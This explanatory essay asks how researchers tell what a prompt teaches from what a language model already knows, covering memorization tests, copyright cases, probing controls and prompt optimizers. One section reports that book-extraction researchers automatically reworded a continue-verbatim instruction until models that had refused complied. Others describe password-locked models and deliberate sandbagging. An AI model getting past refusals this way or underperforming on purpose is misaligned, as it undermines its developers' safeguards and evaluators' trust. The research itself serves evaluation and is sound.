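In one case they asked Llama-2-7B-chat for a famous quote and let the search add tokens to the request. With the two tokens "Iron imper" added, the model produced a 16-word quotation that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". If the quotation takes 24 tokens, the ratio of quotation tokens to added tokens is 12. They do not count the request, whose roughly six tokens would lower the ratio to 3. The second token also supplies the start of the quotation. But two tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 carry only about 30 bits, enough to pick one text out of nearly a billion that the model already holds but far too little to encode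 the sentence.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested Pythia-1.4B on several kinds of text:

- Of 100 famous quotations, 47% had a ratio above 1, and the average was 1.17.
- Of 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, none did.
- Of sentences from Associated Press articles that appeared in November 2023, after the model's training, none did.
- Some Wikipedia sentences from the training data did, among them sentences that appear on many websites.

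By the counting argument, the search was almost certain to fail on the random strings, so the news sentences are the more informative control. Pythia can predict ordinary English fairly well, so short prompts for those sentences might have existed, but the search found none.

The ratio also detects text that a developer has tried to remove. Other researchers had trained a Llama-2 model to forget the Harry Potter books, and it no longer answered questions about them. Prompts found by search still made the model produce 50% of the Harry Potter answers, compared with 57% before that training.

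### What the ratio misses

The search may miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio is a lower limit, and a ratio below 1 does not show that a text is absent from the weights. The ratio also depends on exact wording. When Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the 100 quotations, the share with a ratio above 1 fell to 11%. They take this drop as a sign that the ratio measures memory for exact text. That doesn't easily explain the remaining 11%, since a new paraphrase is unlikely to have been in the training data. Perhaps some paraphrases barely differed from the originals.

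A prompt such as "count from 1 to 1000" has a very high ratio, although the model may produce the numbers by following a rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider such cases a grey area and restrict their claims to creative works.

Counting tokens also treats all tokens as equally informative. A predictable sentence contains far fewer bits than a random string of the same length, so a general-purpose compression program can shorten it without having seen it. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore consider a stricter threshold, the compression ratio that such a program achieves on the same text, and far fewer texts count as memorized under it. Prompt value avoids this problem by counting bits, but calculating it requires the model's probabilities.

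The rule makes sense only for hard prompts. If a vector counted as one token, the vectors Kuratov and colleagues tuned would give ratios above 1,000 even for texts the model had never seen.

### One model writes the prompts for another

In *Alpaca against Vicuna*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024) let a second language model write the prompts, in readable English. The models under test included Alpaca, Vicuna and Tulu, three versions of Llama that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The researchers took passages of 200, 300 or 500 tokens from the training data and treated the last two thirds of each as the target. The procedure has four steps:

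1. GPT-4 turns the passage into an instruction that might produce it.
2. The prompt-writing model, Zephyr 7B, rewrites the instruction in 24 ways.
3. The tested model answers all 24, and a program scores them.
4. The best one becomes the starting point for the next round, for three rounds in all.

Since the prompt writer could simply paste in the target, the score includes a penalty:

score = α × overlap(answer, target) − (1 − α) × overlap(prompt, target)

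Overlap runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If α is one half, a prompt that contains the whole target scores 0 when the model repeats the target, and a prompt with an overlap of 0.10 scores 0.13 when the answer has an overlap of 0.36.

On passages from books, Tulu's answers to the written prompts overlapped with the target by 0.233 on average, compared with 0.172 when the researchers prompted it with the passage's own opening. The written prompts also overlapped slightly less with the target than the openings did (0.079 against 0.093). On computer code, the answers' overlap rose from 0.274 with the openings to 0.359 with the written prompts.

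The penalty discourages prompts that share words with the target, but a prompt can still describe the target's content. In the main experiments, GPT-4 saw the full passage, including the target, when it wrote the first instruction. If the target is a program that counts the lines in a file, a request for "a function that opens a file and returns its number of lines" has few words in common with the code, yet any competent model will answer with something similar. Overlaps of 0.2 to 0.36 are also far from verbatim copying. They could come from memory, or from a good description and general skill, and finding out how much each contributes would require running the same procedure on passages the model had not seen in training. Kassem and colleagues describe these experiments as an upper bound on what an attacker could extract. They also tested a more realistic version, in which the prompt writer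 sees only the opening and a classifier guesses which prompts will work.

### Whole books from a first sentence

Researchers usually test for memorized text by taking 100 tokens of training data, giving the model the first 50 and checking whether it writes the other 50 exactly. The prompt is as long as the output, so an exact match alone would not satisfy the rule of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which requires a shorter prompt. It is still strong evidence of memorization, because the opening of a passage normally doesn't contain the rest of it. Prompt length limits how much of an answer a prompt could contain, but the actual amount may be much smaller.

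For books, even the length rule is enough to show that the text came from the model. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues extracted entire novels almost word for word from the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, starting from a short piece of the original text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues then tried four deployed commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Their first prompt was a 14-word instruction to continue the text verbatim, plus a snippet from the first sentence or two of the book. If the reply roughly matched the true continuation, they kept asking the model to go on.

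Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the instruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers automatically reworded it until a version worked. The table shows one run per model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The last column counts only long, nearly verbatim stretches.

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
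| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The later requests contained none of the book except what the model had already written. The researchers did use the true text to decide which altered instruction had worked, but that choice added little information. Picking one of 258 attempts supplies at most about 8 bits, and one of 5,179 at most about 12, less than a single token can carry. Nearly all of the recovered text must therefore have come from the weights.

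The settings differed between models, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models. They also tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. The experiments ran in August and September 2025, and the companies have released newer models since. In December 2025 the procedure still worked on some of the tested systems.

### OpenAI and The New York Times

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026), the newspaper also alleged that the chatbot sometimes reproduced its material verbatim. OpenAI replied that the newspaper's examples came from contrived prompts.

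A prompt can be contrived in two ways. If it contains the passage that the model then prints, the output is not evidence that the weights store the passage. If it contains only an article's opening, or odd wording that no reader would use, the continuation must still have come from the model, and the objection that the prompt is contrived concerns only how often real users would see such an output.

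OpenAI has since argued mainly that verbatim outputs are rare. In an October 2026 brief, it reported that its expert had found 24 in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary on PayAuthors, a site that campaigns for authors. Matthew Sag, a law professor whose filing OpenAI has quoted in support, likewise argues in his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that courts should judge outputs "under realistic conditions".

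The publishers dispute the sample itself. OpenAI first offered the 20 million chats, then proposed to hand over only those that a keyword search matched to the plaintiffs' works. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein ordered the company in January 2026 to produce all 20 million. By August the plaintiffs were seeking sanctions that could bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the company denied having misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material.

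Few users ask a chatbot to recite an old article, so even if the count is right and users rarely obtained copies, the weights could still contain the articles. The Hungarian news site Qubit, in *Nyilvánosságra került, hogy egy Microsoft-vezető szerint az AI-modellek lopásra épülnek* (2026), describes an unsealed brief in which the Times's lawyers report that OpenAI employees expected in 2022 that GPT-4 would memorize a great deal and be surprisingly good at repeating text word for word.

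In April 2025 Stein refused to dismiss several of the claims in the combined cases, but he dismissed one about summaries because he found them too unlike the original articles (Diab (2026), *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*). The remaining dispute is largely about fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The US Justice Department has backed OpenAI on fair use. At the start of November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling (Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

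Rijo also describes a filing by the Wikimedia Foundation, which thinks the training was probably fair use but objects to ChatGPT fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. A fetched page becomes part of the model's input, so the text comes from the prompt even though the user didn't type it. A verbatim answer from a chatbot with web access isn't evidence of memorization unless someone has ruled out a search.

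### Song lyrics in Munich

In the German case, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The prompts were simple questions such as "What are the lyrics to the song [title]?", and ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics almost unchanged, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*.

OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns instead of particular texts, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. It also pointed out that the model outputs only probabilities, which a separate step involving chance turns into text (BananaIP, *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability*). This describes the mechanism correctly but doesn't explain why the lyrics appeared. For a given 100-token text to appear in even one answer out of ten, its tokens must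 have an average probability of about 0.98 each. A model that assigns such probabilities after a prompt containing little more than the title has stored the text in every practical sense.

On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court Munich I ruled largely for GEMA. It reasoned that the outputs were too long and complex to match the lyrics by coincidence, which is close to the counting argument behind the compression ratio. The parties agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so the court didn't have to infer this from the outputs. The court held that memorized lyrics in a model's weights are a copy under German law, that the European exception for text and data mining doesn't cover lasting copies, and that OpenAI, not its users, is responsible for the outputs (Mondaq, *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*).

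OpenAI has appealed, saying the judgment rests on a misunderstanding because models do not keep copies of training data that someone could simply retrieve (Deutschlandfunk, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*, 2026). In July 2026 the same court ordered the music generator Suno to pay damages in another case brought by GEMA (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). It again held that a model contains a copy of a work if someone can get the work out of it, and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music inexactly. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that this contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

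### How far the caution about outputs reaches

The Munich principle needs a limit on what counts as getting a work out of a model. Jiang and Haghtalab made GPT-2 print a news sentence from 2025, and urged caution about using such outputs as evidence in copyright disputes, especially when the inputs fall outside typical usage.

Their result concerns input vectors, so it doesn't carry over directly to typed prompts. For typed prompts, the risk of a false conclusion depends on how much of the text the prompt could contain. The risk is high if the prompt includes the passage, and considerable if an automatic search found a prompt about as long as the output. It is negligible if a question names a song and a chatbot without web access replies with several verses.

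Even then, the output shows only that the text is in the weights, not which document the model learned it from. Popular lyrics and news articles are copied and quoted in many places, so a model can learn an article without its developer copying the newspaper's own website. To establish where the text came from, a court needs the training data or, as in Munich, an agreement between the parties.

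## How do experiments tell what a prompt taught from what the model knew?

Song lyrics are long enough that counting tokens can show whether they came from the prompt or the model, but a birthplace or a sum is only a few tokens long and fits in almost any prompt. For short answers, researchers use controls. They run the same prompt search on an untrained network or on a task with arbitrary answers, or they hide a skill in a model and see which methods find it.

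### Facts from a network that has learned none

LAMA is a set of about 34,000 facts that researchers compiled in 2019 to measure what language models know. It covers 41 relations, such as place of birth and manufacturer. Each relation has a handwritten sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and the model fills the gap with one token. The researchers called the score a lower limit on the model's knowledge, since a better sentence might bring out more facts.

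Other researchers then searched for better prompts. For each relation, they collected about 1,000 facts that were not in LAMA and looked for the prompt that scored best on them. This seemed unlikely to reveal LAMA's answers, because learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* showed that it wasn't safe. They first built a better search that tunes a soft prompt for each relation. It raised BERT's score from 31.1% with the handwritten sentences to 48.6%. Then they asked how many of the test facts someone could guess from only the example facts used in the search. In the "native language" relation, 60% of the answers are French, so a prompt that makes BERT answer "French" for everybody scores 60%. A simple classifier that counts words learned that things with "Chevrolet" in their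 name are made by Chevrolet. It got 24.6% of LAMA right without any language model.

The main control tuned prompts in the same way for a BERT with random weights. On a slightly smaller test set, soft prompts scored 50.8% with the trained BERT and 19.9% with the random one. The random network contained no facts, so the 19.9% must come from the examples, and nearly all of it came from giving the most common answer every time.

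BERT may know some of the facts that are easy to guess, so subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 does not show that it knows 30.9% of the facts. Zhong and colleagues instead split the test set. They called a fact easy if the word-counting classifier predicted it, or if a BERT that started with random weights or random token vectors predicted it after full training on the examples. About 31% of the facts were easy. The table shows the percentage of facts that BERT got right.

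| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Best of several rewordings | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| Hard prompt from a token search | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Tuned soft prompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

The hard prompt gained 26.7 points over the handwritten one on easy facts and only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its improvement may have come from the examples. The soft prompt gained 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. Its gain on hard facts is the best evidence that tuning brought out knowledge BERT already had, but Zhong and colleagues warn that subtler patterns in the examples might explain some of the correct answers there too.

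Results on a blank network can also understate how much a prompt learned from the examples. Hard prompts scored 0.0% on the blank network, but on the trained BERT, the hard prompts for six relations produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. After a person's name, the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", with an arrow between them, made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. The search had excluded prompts that contained a correct answer, but this prompt needed only words associated with the answer. A blank network has no such associations for a search over typed tokens to use.

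Small changes to a prompt can have the same effect. When a search added the word "a" to the handwritten prompt "has the position of", the share of BERT's answers that were "bishop" rose from 9.5% to 50.9%. "Bishop" is the correct answer in 27.3% of cases.

In another relation, citizenship, rewording seems to have removed a real obstacle. The handwritten prompt, "[person] is ___ citizen", scored 0.0%. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT filled the gap with "Danish", an adjective that suits the sentence, but the answer key contains only names of countries. Changing the prompt to "[person] is a citizen of ___" raised the score to 41.5%, while a tuned prompt on the blank network reached 10.0%. The new wording made the form of the answer clear, but most of the correct answers came from BERT.

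### What untrained networks can do

The control assumes that an untrained network contributes nothing, which is roughly true for facts but less true for procedures. In 2018, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker makes a trained image network do a different task, such as counting squares instead of labelling photographs, by changing only its input. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, found that something similar works on untrained networks.

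In one experiment, researchers trained only the vectors that encode input tokens and decode output tokens, leaving the rest of the transformer at its random starting values. This is more powerful than a prompt because it changes how the network reads every token. With vectors of 1,024 entries, the networks reached 100% accuracy on four tasks: addition that wraps around at 199, addition of ten-digit numbers, looking up an item in a list, and checking whether parentheses balance. The wrap-around sums in the test were not in the training data. With 16 entries, accuracy on those sums was 1.3%.

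Zhong and Andreas explain this by the size of the network. A wide random network already contains many different computations, and training finds an encoding of the inputs that uses the right one. The random network is much worse at memorizing. When the task was to memorize a random number for each of 262,144 pairs of numbers, an ordinarily trained network with vectors of 128 entries got 80.54% right and the random one got 4.53%.

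They also trained only the input vectors, which is closer to writing a prompt. Accuracy stayed at 100% on three of the tasks but fell to 1.2% on unseen wrap-around sums. So for some procedures, finding the right input encoding is enough, and success on a trained model would be weak evidence of what the model had learned in training.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a result for soft prompts themselves. Their network has a single attention layer and random weights throughout, and it receives a point and returns a number. They show that, for any function whose values change gradually, there is almost certainly a soft prompt that makes this network approximate it. The same prompt works for every input. They construct it as follows:

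1. Take n sample points and the function's value at each.
2. For each sample, solve a set of linear equations to find a prompt vector that receives a lot of attention when the question is close to the sample and little when it is far away.
3. The attention layer then returns an average of the samples' values, in which the nearest samples count most.
4. Raise the attention on all prompt vectors so far that the question's attention to itself no longer matters.

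Suppose the function is squaring and the question is 2.5, so the correct answer is 6.25. If the nearest samples are 2 and 3 and the others are too far away to matter, the network returns the average of 4 and 9, which is 6.5. With samples at 2.4 and 2.6, it returns 6.26.

The prompt is therefore a table of answers, and the network only interpolates between them. For functions without abrupt changes of slope or value, in the simplest case Hsu and Lai cover, the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of vectors in the prompt and d is the number of dimensions along which the input can vary. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes about 32 times as many vectors when d is 1, and a million times as many when d is 10.

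With enough vectors, a blank network will therefore pass any test of this kind, so success alone can't separate the two cases when a blank-model control allows very long soft prompts. Comparing prompt lengths is more useful. If the trained model needs five vectors for a task and the blank one needs 5,000, the trained model must have supplied most of what the task requires. Hsu and Lai's theorem covers a network that returns numbers, and they did not test it on language models.

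### Random labels and the cost of learning

Researchers who study probes had already met this problem. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors may contain the property, or the probe may have learned it from its own training data.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as a check on probes. They assigned each word a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7, and trained the same probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can get them right only by memorizing them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a smaller one scores 96% and 70%. The smaller probe's selectivity is 26 points and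 the larger one's is 5, so the smaller probe's result is better evidence about the model's vectors.

To apply this to prompts, a researcher can replace the correct answers to the training questions with random ones and rerun the prompt search. If the search reaches 80% with the real answers and 75% with the random ones, the prompt has room to store answers, so the 80% is little evidence that the model already knew them. Soft prompts usually have that room. Five of BERT's vectors, with 768 entries of 16 bits each, take up 61,440 bits, while 800 one-token answers need at most about 12,000.

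This control can't measure whether a prompt learned something that helps on held-out problems, because nobody can predict random answers to new questions. LAMA's test facts were held out, but the prompts still gained from their resemblance to the training examples. Zhong and colleagues therefore randomized the inputs, giving BERT random vectors for all its tokens but keeping the rest of its weights. The vector for "football" then carried no learned meaning, but the word still appeared in the names of organisations that belong to FIFA, and a prompt could pick up this pattern.

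In the "member of" relation, soft prompts scored 45.8% on this scrambled BERT. But on the intact BERT, the handwritten sentence, which was written without training examples, scored 67.1%, slightly more than the tuned prompt's 64.0%. A high control score therefore shows how much a prompt could have learned from its examples, but it doesn't show that the prompt did learn it or that the model lacked the knowledge.

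Selectivity depends only on final accuracy. In 2020, Voita and Titov suggested measuring how much data a probe needs to reach that accuracy, expressed as a message length. A sender transmits the labels of a dataset to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender sends the first batch in full, then both sides train the same probe on it and use its predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits. They retrain after each batch, and the total number of bits sent is the description length.

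Without a probe, 1,000 yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits to encode. If a probe needs 100 labels before it can encode the rest at 0.2 bits each, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.2 = 280 bits. If it needs 500 labels, the total is 500 + 500 × 0.2 = 600 bits. The first probe had much less to learn, although both end with the same accuracy.

The same method works for prompts, with a prompt search replacing the probe's training. The search should need few examples to bring out an existing skill and many to teach the task. Needing few examples doesn't show that the model already had the skill if the task has a shortcut, since ten examples are enough to learn that "French" is a good guess. A comparison with the blank network can reveal this, but it won't catch every shortcut that a trained model makes available, as the "bishop" prompt shows.

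### Skills hidden on purpose

With all of these controls, researchers still have to infer what the trained model knew. They can avoid this by planting the skill, as Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did with password-locked models like those described earlier, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*.

They count a model as possessing a skill if it shows the skill for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the skill. For translating single French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French-English dictionary is not. They make a locked model in three steps:

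1. Train a strong model on the task, such as a 7-billion-weight coding model that learns from GPT-4's solutions.
2. Train a much smaller model to imitate the strong one, which it does badly.
3. Train a copy of the strong model's starting version to answer like the strong model if the password stands before and after the problem, and like the weak model otherwise.

In 80% of the training examples for weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, so that the model would react only to the right one. The model learned the right password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", as an arbitrary signal. Because the password sounds like ordinary advice, someone who saw only the jump in accuracy might conclude that the model had learned to read carefully.

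Greenblatt and colleagues did not measure how much prompting alone recovers. They did not try to protect the models against prompts that get around training, and they say the models are poorly suited to judging such methods. They report that examples in the prompt were sometimes not enough on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, but this is partly because they had trained the locked model to answer badly even after a correct worked example.

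The main experiments used further training. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so this quick recovery suggests the model already had the skill. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a letter from A to D contains much less information than a full solution.

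As a check, they trained locked models on the weak model's answers, which contain no strong solutions. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so some unlocking comes from disturbing the lock rather than from the content of the demonstrations, but this effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations.

*The Elicitation Game* tested prompting on ordinary password-locked models and on a sturdier kind, in which training disrupts the model's internal computation when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought back the hidden skill in both kinds. On coding tasks, only further training worked on the sturdier models. So a thorough attempt with prompts can miss a skill that the model certainly has, and the result depends on both the task and the type of lock.

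In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform on a test. They induced sandbagging with a prompt that gives the model a reason to answer wrongly, and compared the results with those from a prompt that asks for correct answers. The weights are the same in both cases, so the model still has any ability under the first prompt that it shows under the second.

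Attention heads are the separate units that make up an attention layer. Niyigaba and colleagues recorded the heads' outputs on 400 MMLU questions and linked heads whose outputs varied together. Under the sandbagging prompt, heads had fewer links within their own groups. This held for all four models and all four methods of grouping the heads. The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links, and accuracy under the sandbagging prompt rose.

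Switching off any heads might disturb the sandbagging, so they also switched off random sets of the same size, including sets from the same layers and sets with the same number of links. Switching off the chosen heads recovered more than the average for each kind of random set in all 16 combinations. Accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points. Since switching off a head adds no information about a question, the recovered answers must have come from the model. But the procedure starts from a comparison with an honest prompt, and an evaluator who has one can usually use that prompt instead.

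Planted skills may also be easier to find than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they specially trained their models on the skill the models hide, and that a real model may hide a skill for reasons much more complicated than a missing password. These experiments also test for only one of the two errors, because they show when a method misses a skill but would count a prompt that supplies the answer as a success. To detect the second error, an evaluator has to run the same prompts on a model known to lack the skill, such as the weak model that the locked one imitates.

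### A list of fifteen family words

Prompts can also supply part of a task without supplying any answer. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) gave four models 500 puzzles about family relations, each in two versions. One version uses ordinary words. For example, Ben is Eric's parent, Julia and Ben are siblings, and Julia is female, and the model must work out what Julia is to Eric. The other version defines made-up words, such as "nuk" for parent and "wug" for sibling, and uses them to state the same facts. The answer to both is "aunt."

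All four models did better with the ordinary words, by 5.4 to 35.6 points, so they often failed the check that an answer should stay the same when only the wording changes. In a follow-up with harder puzzles, Pashby compared three prompts. One asked for a relation without further help, one listed the 15 permitted answers, and one gave each of those answers a letter and asked for the letter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models answered without a separate reasoning step.

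| Model and prompt | Ordinary words | Made-up words | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, no list | 92.0 | 56.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, list of answers | 95.6 | 91.6 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, letters | 99.4 | 99.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no list | 61.2 | 49.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, list of answers | 78.8 | 88.6 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, letters | 87.2 | 89.0 | −1.8 |

The list was the same for every puzzle and didn't indicate which answer was right. Picking at random from it would succeed about 7% of the time, so guessing can't explain Gemma's rise from 56.4% to 91.6% on the made-up words. The list gives the possible answers, which rules out replies such as "sister" or "father". Qwen3.8-27B often gave such replies in the main experiment, and the test counts them as wrong.

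Another result suggests that Gemma could already combine the relations. When it had no list but could reason for up to 512 tokens before answering, it got 99.6% of the original puzzles right with ordinary words and 99.8% with made-up ones. The list and the reasoning each seem to have made an existing skill usable, though the two experiments used different puzzles.

Pashby does not claim to know which step the list helped with. It may have made the definitions easier to apply or the final word easier to choose, and the letters added a small lookup task. The made-up versions are also longer and sometimes state the facts in a different order. With the list, Qwen3.8-27B did better on the made-up words than on the ordinary ones, which would be hard to explain if the gap measured only how much the model knew about families.

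## What does it show when a discovered prompt works on new problems?

Success on new problems shows that a discovered prompt does more than list the answers to the problems used to find it. The prompt may bring out a skill the model already had, teach the model a method, or only fix the format of its answers, and any of these can raise the score on new problems. Researchers can learn more by trying the prompt on other tasks and models. A theorem also limits how far a score can drop on new problems, and the limit is tighter for prompts to which a language model assigns high probability.

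### The test and its hard case

The test has three steps:

1. Find the prompt on one set of problems, by hand or by automatic search.
2. Freeze it, so that nobody changes a word from then on.
3. Score it on held-out problems, and compare the result with the score of a plain prompt on the same problems.

A prompt that only lists the training answers gains nothing in the third step, while general advice can still help.

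The hard case is a prompt that contains a full method for an unfamiliar task. Suppose somebody invents an operation called weaving, which alternates the digits of two three-digit numbers and reverses the result. Alternating the digits of 123 and 456 gives 142536, which reverses to 635241. If a prompt states this rule, any model that can follow it will weave new pairs correctly, although no model could have known the rule beforehand. As with the addition program in Qiu and colleagues' transformer, the whole method comes from the prompt. Success on new problems therefore shows that the prompt does more than list answers, but the prompt may still have taught the model the method.

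With a real task, the evaluator doesn't know whether the model needed the explanation in the prompt. If a prompt spells out long multiplication, the evaluator can replace the explanation with the words "use long multiplication". If the score stays the same, the model already knew the method and needed only its name. The evaluator can also put a deliberate mistake into the explanation. A model that depends on the explanation will repeat the mistake in its answers. This check is less conclusive, because a model that can already multiply may either ignore the mistake or follow it.

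Held-out problems also tend to share the quirks of the training problems, because they usually come from the same collection. So a prompt that made BERT answer "French" every time could do well on LAMA's native-language questions.

### From training problems to test problems

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, an early search of this kind. At each step, one language model is given the 20 best instructions so far, their scores and three sample problems, and writes eight new instructions. The model under test then uses each new instruction on training problems. For GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the search used about 260 training problems, and the final test used 1,319 others. The table shows the percentage that Google's PaLM 2-L solved.

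| Instruction | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's solve the problem." (starting point) | 60.5 | 60.8 |
| "Let's do the math!" | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2 | 80.2 |

With no instruction, the model solved 34.0% of the test problems. The instructions are four to ten words long and mention no particular problem, so they can't contain the answers, and the ability to solve the problems must have come from the weights. The test scores are slightly inflated because the paper's table lists the instruction with the highest test score for each pair of models.

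An instruction's meaning doesn't explain its score very well. On the same test, "Let's think step by step." reached 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." reached 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." reached only 49.4%.

The gap between training and test scores was larger when the search had fewer problems. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, OPRO had at most 50 training examples per task, and Yang and colleagues report that training scores were often 5 to 20 points above test scores. OPRO's results also depended on the model. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tried the method with LLaMA-2-70b, and it produced the instruction "The correlation is present". With that instruction, the model solved 27.98% of the GSM8K test, compared with 39.35% with "Let's think step by step".

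Later optimizers write much longer prompts. GEPA, by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, works as follows:

1. Run the current prompt on three training problems and record the model's reasoning, its scores and any feedback in words, such as a compiler's error messages.
2. Give all of this to a language model, which writes a revised prompt.
3. If the revision does better on the three problems, score it on a separate validation set.
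4. Pick the next prompt to revise from those that hold the best score on at least one validation problem, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a single early success.
5. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average on the validation set, and test it on held-out problems.

The average held-out score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini on six benchmarks rose from 53.03% to 65.22%. The largest gain, from 38.00% to 69.00%, was on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several Wikipedia articles. One of the original prompts for this task had nine words and asked the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary. The optimized version is several hundred words long. It explains that the first search has already happened and that the new query should target documents still missing, and it describes how to guess what those are.

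Such a prompt contains no answers to the 300 test questions, but it does teach the model about the task. GEPA tells the revising model to identify "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt, because the model that uses the prompt may not otherwise have it. Much of the HotpotQA gain probably comes from explaining a job that the nine-word baseline prompt failed to explain, so the gain is weak evidence about whether the model could search well.

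The clearest case of teaching is an experiment on writing programs for a new type of AMD chip. When a program failed, the optimizer received relevant passages from technical manuals and could add what it learned to the prompt. GPT-4o's programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average without this help, and 26.85% with a single optimized prompt. The prompt therefore resembles the rule for weaving. But the search used the same tasks as the final measurement, which Agrawal and colleagues call deliberate overfitting, so the experiment doesn't show how the prompt would do on new programs.

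Longer prompts are not always better. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, an optimizer that fills its prompts with solved examples. MIPROv2 raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by only 5.64 points. But prompts tend to grow within a single search. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's final prompts were often about twice as long as the initial ones.

### Newer optimizers

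Researchers have since improved on GEPA, though the ranking depends on the data each method receives. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) proposes CASD, in which a coding agent goes through a fixed pool of data once. Given the same pool, CASD raised held-out scores on four benchmarks by an average of 16.6 points, compared with 10.9 for GEPA and 5.3 for SkillOpt, another recent optimizer. On a test of customer service for a telephone company, GEPA scored below the unoptimized prompt because it had no separate validation set. When GEPA got such a set and could also interact with the test environment, it scored 46.7% on the retail version and CASD scored 40.0%, a difference within the variation between runs.

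*ROMA* (2026) describes GEPA+, a variant of GEPA that scored 32.3% on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, compared with 30.0% for GEPA. GEPA+ needed 150 evaluations to settle on a prompt, and GEPA needed 560.

These searches can still put details of the training problems into a prompt. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can spot false citations, warns that GEPA's revision step receives feedback on each failed item and can easily copy specifics from it. The experiment therefore tuned the prompt on 200 items and scored it on 831 others. *p1* (2026) compares GEPA's prompts with those of a method that trains a model to write prompts, and concludes from reading them that GEPA memorizes while the new method generalizes. But when the new method trained on a single problem, its training score rose and the gain didn't carry over to other problems. Training on two well-chosen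 problems gave the best results on the reasoning benchmarks.

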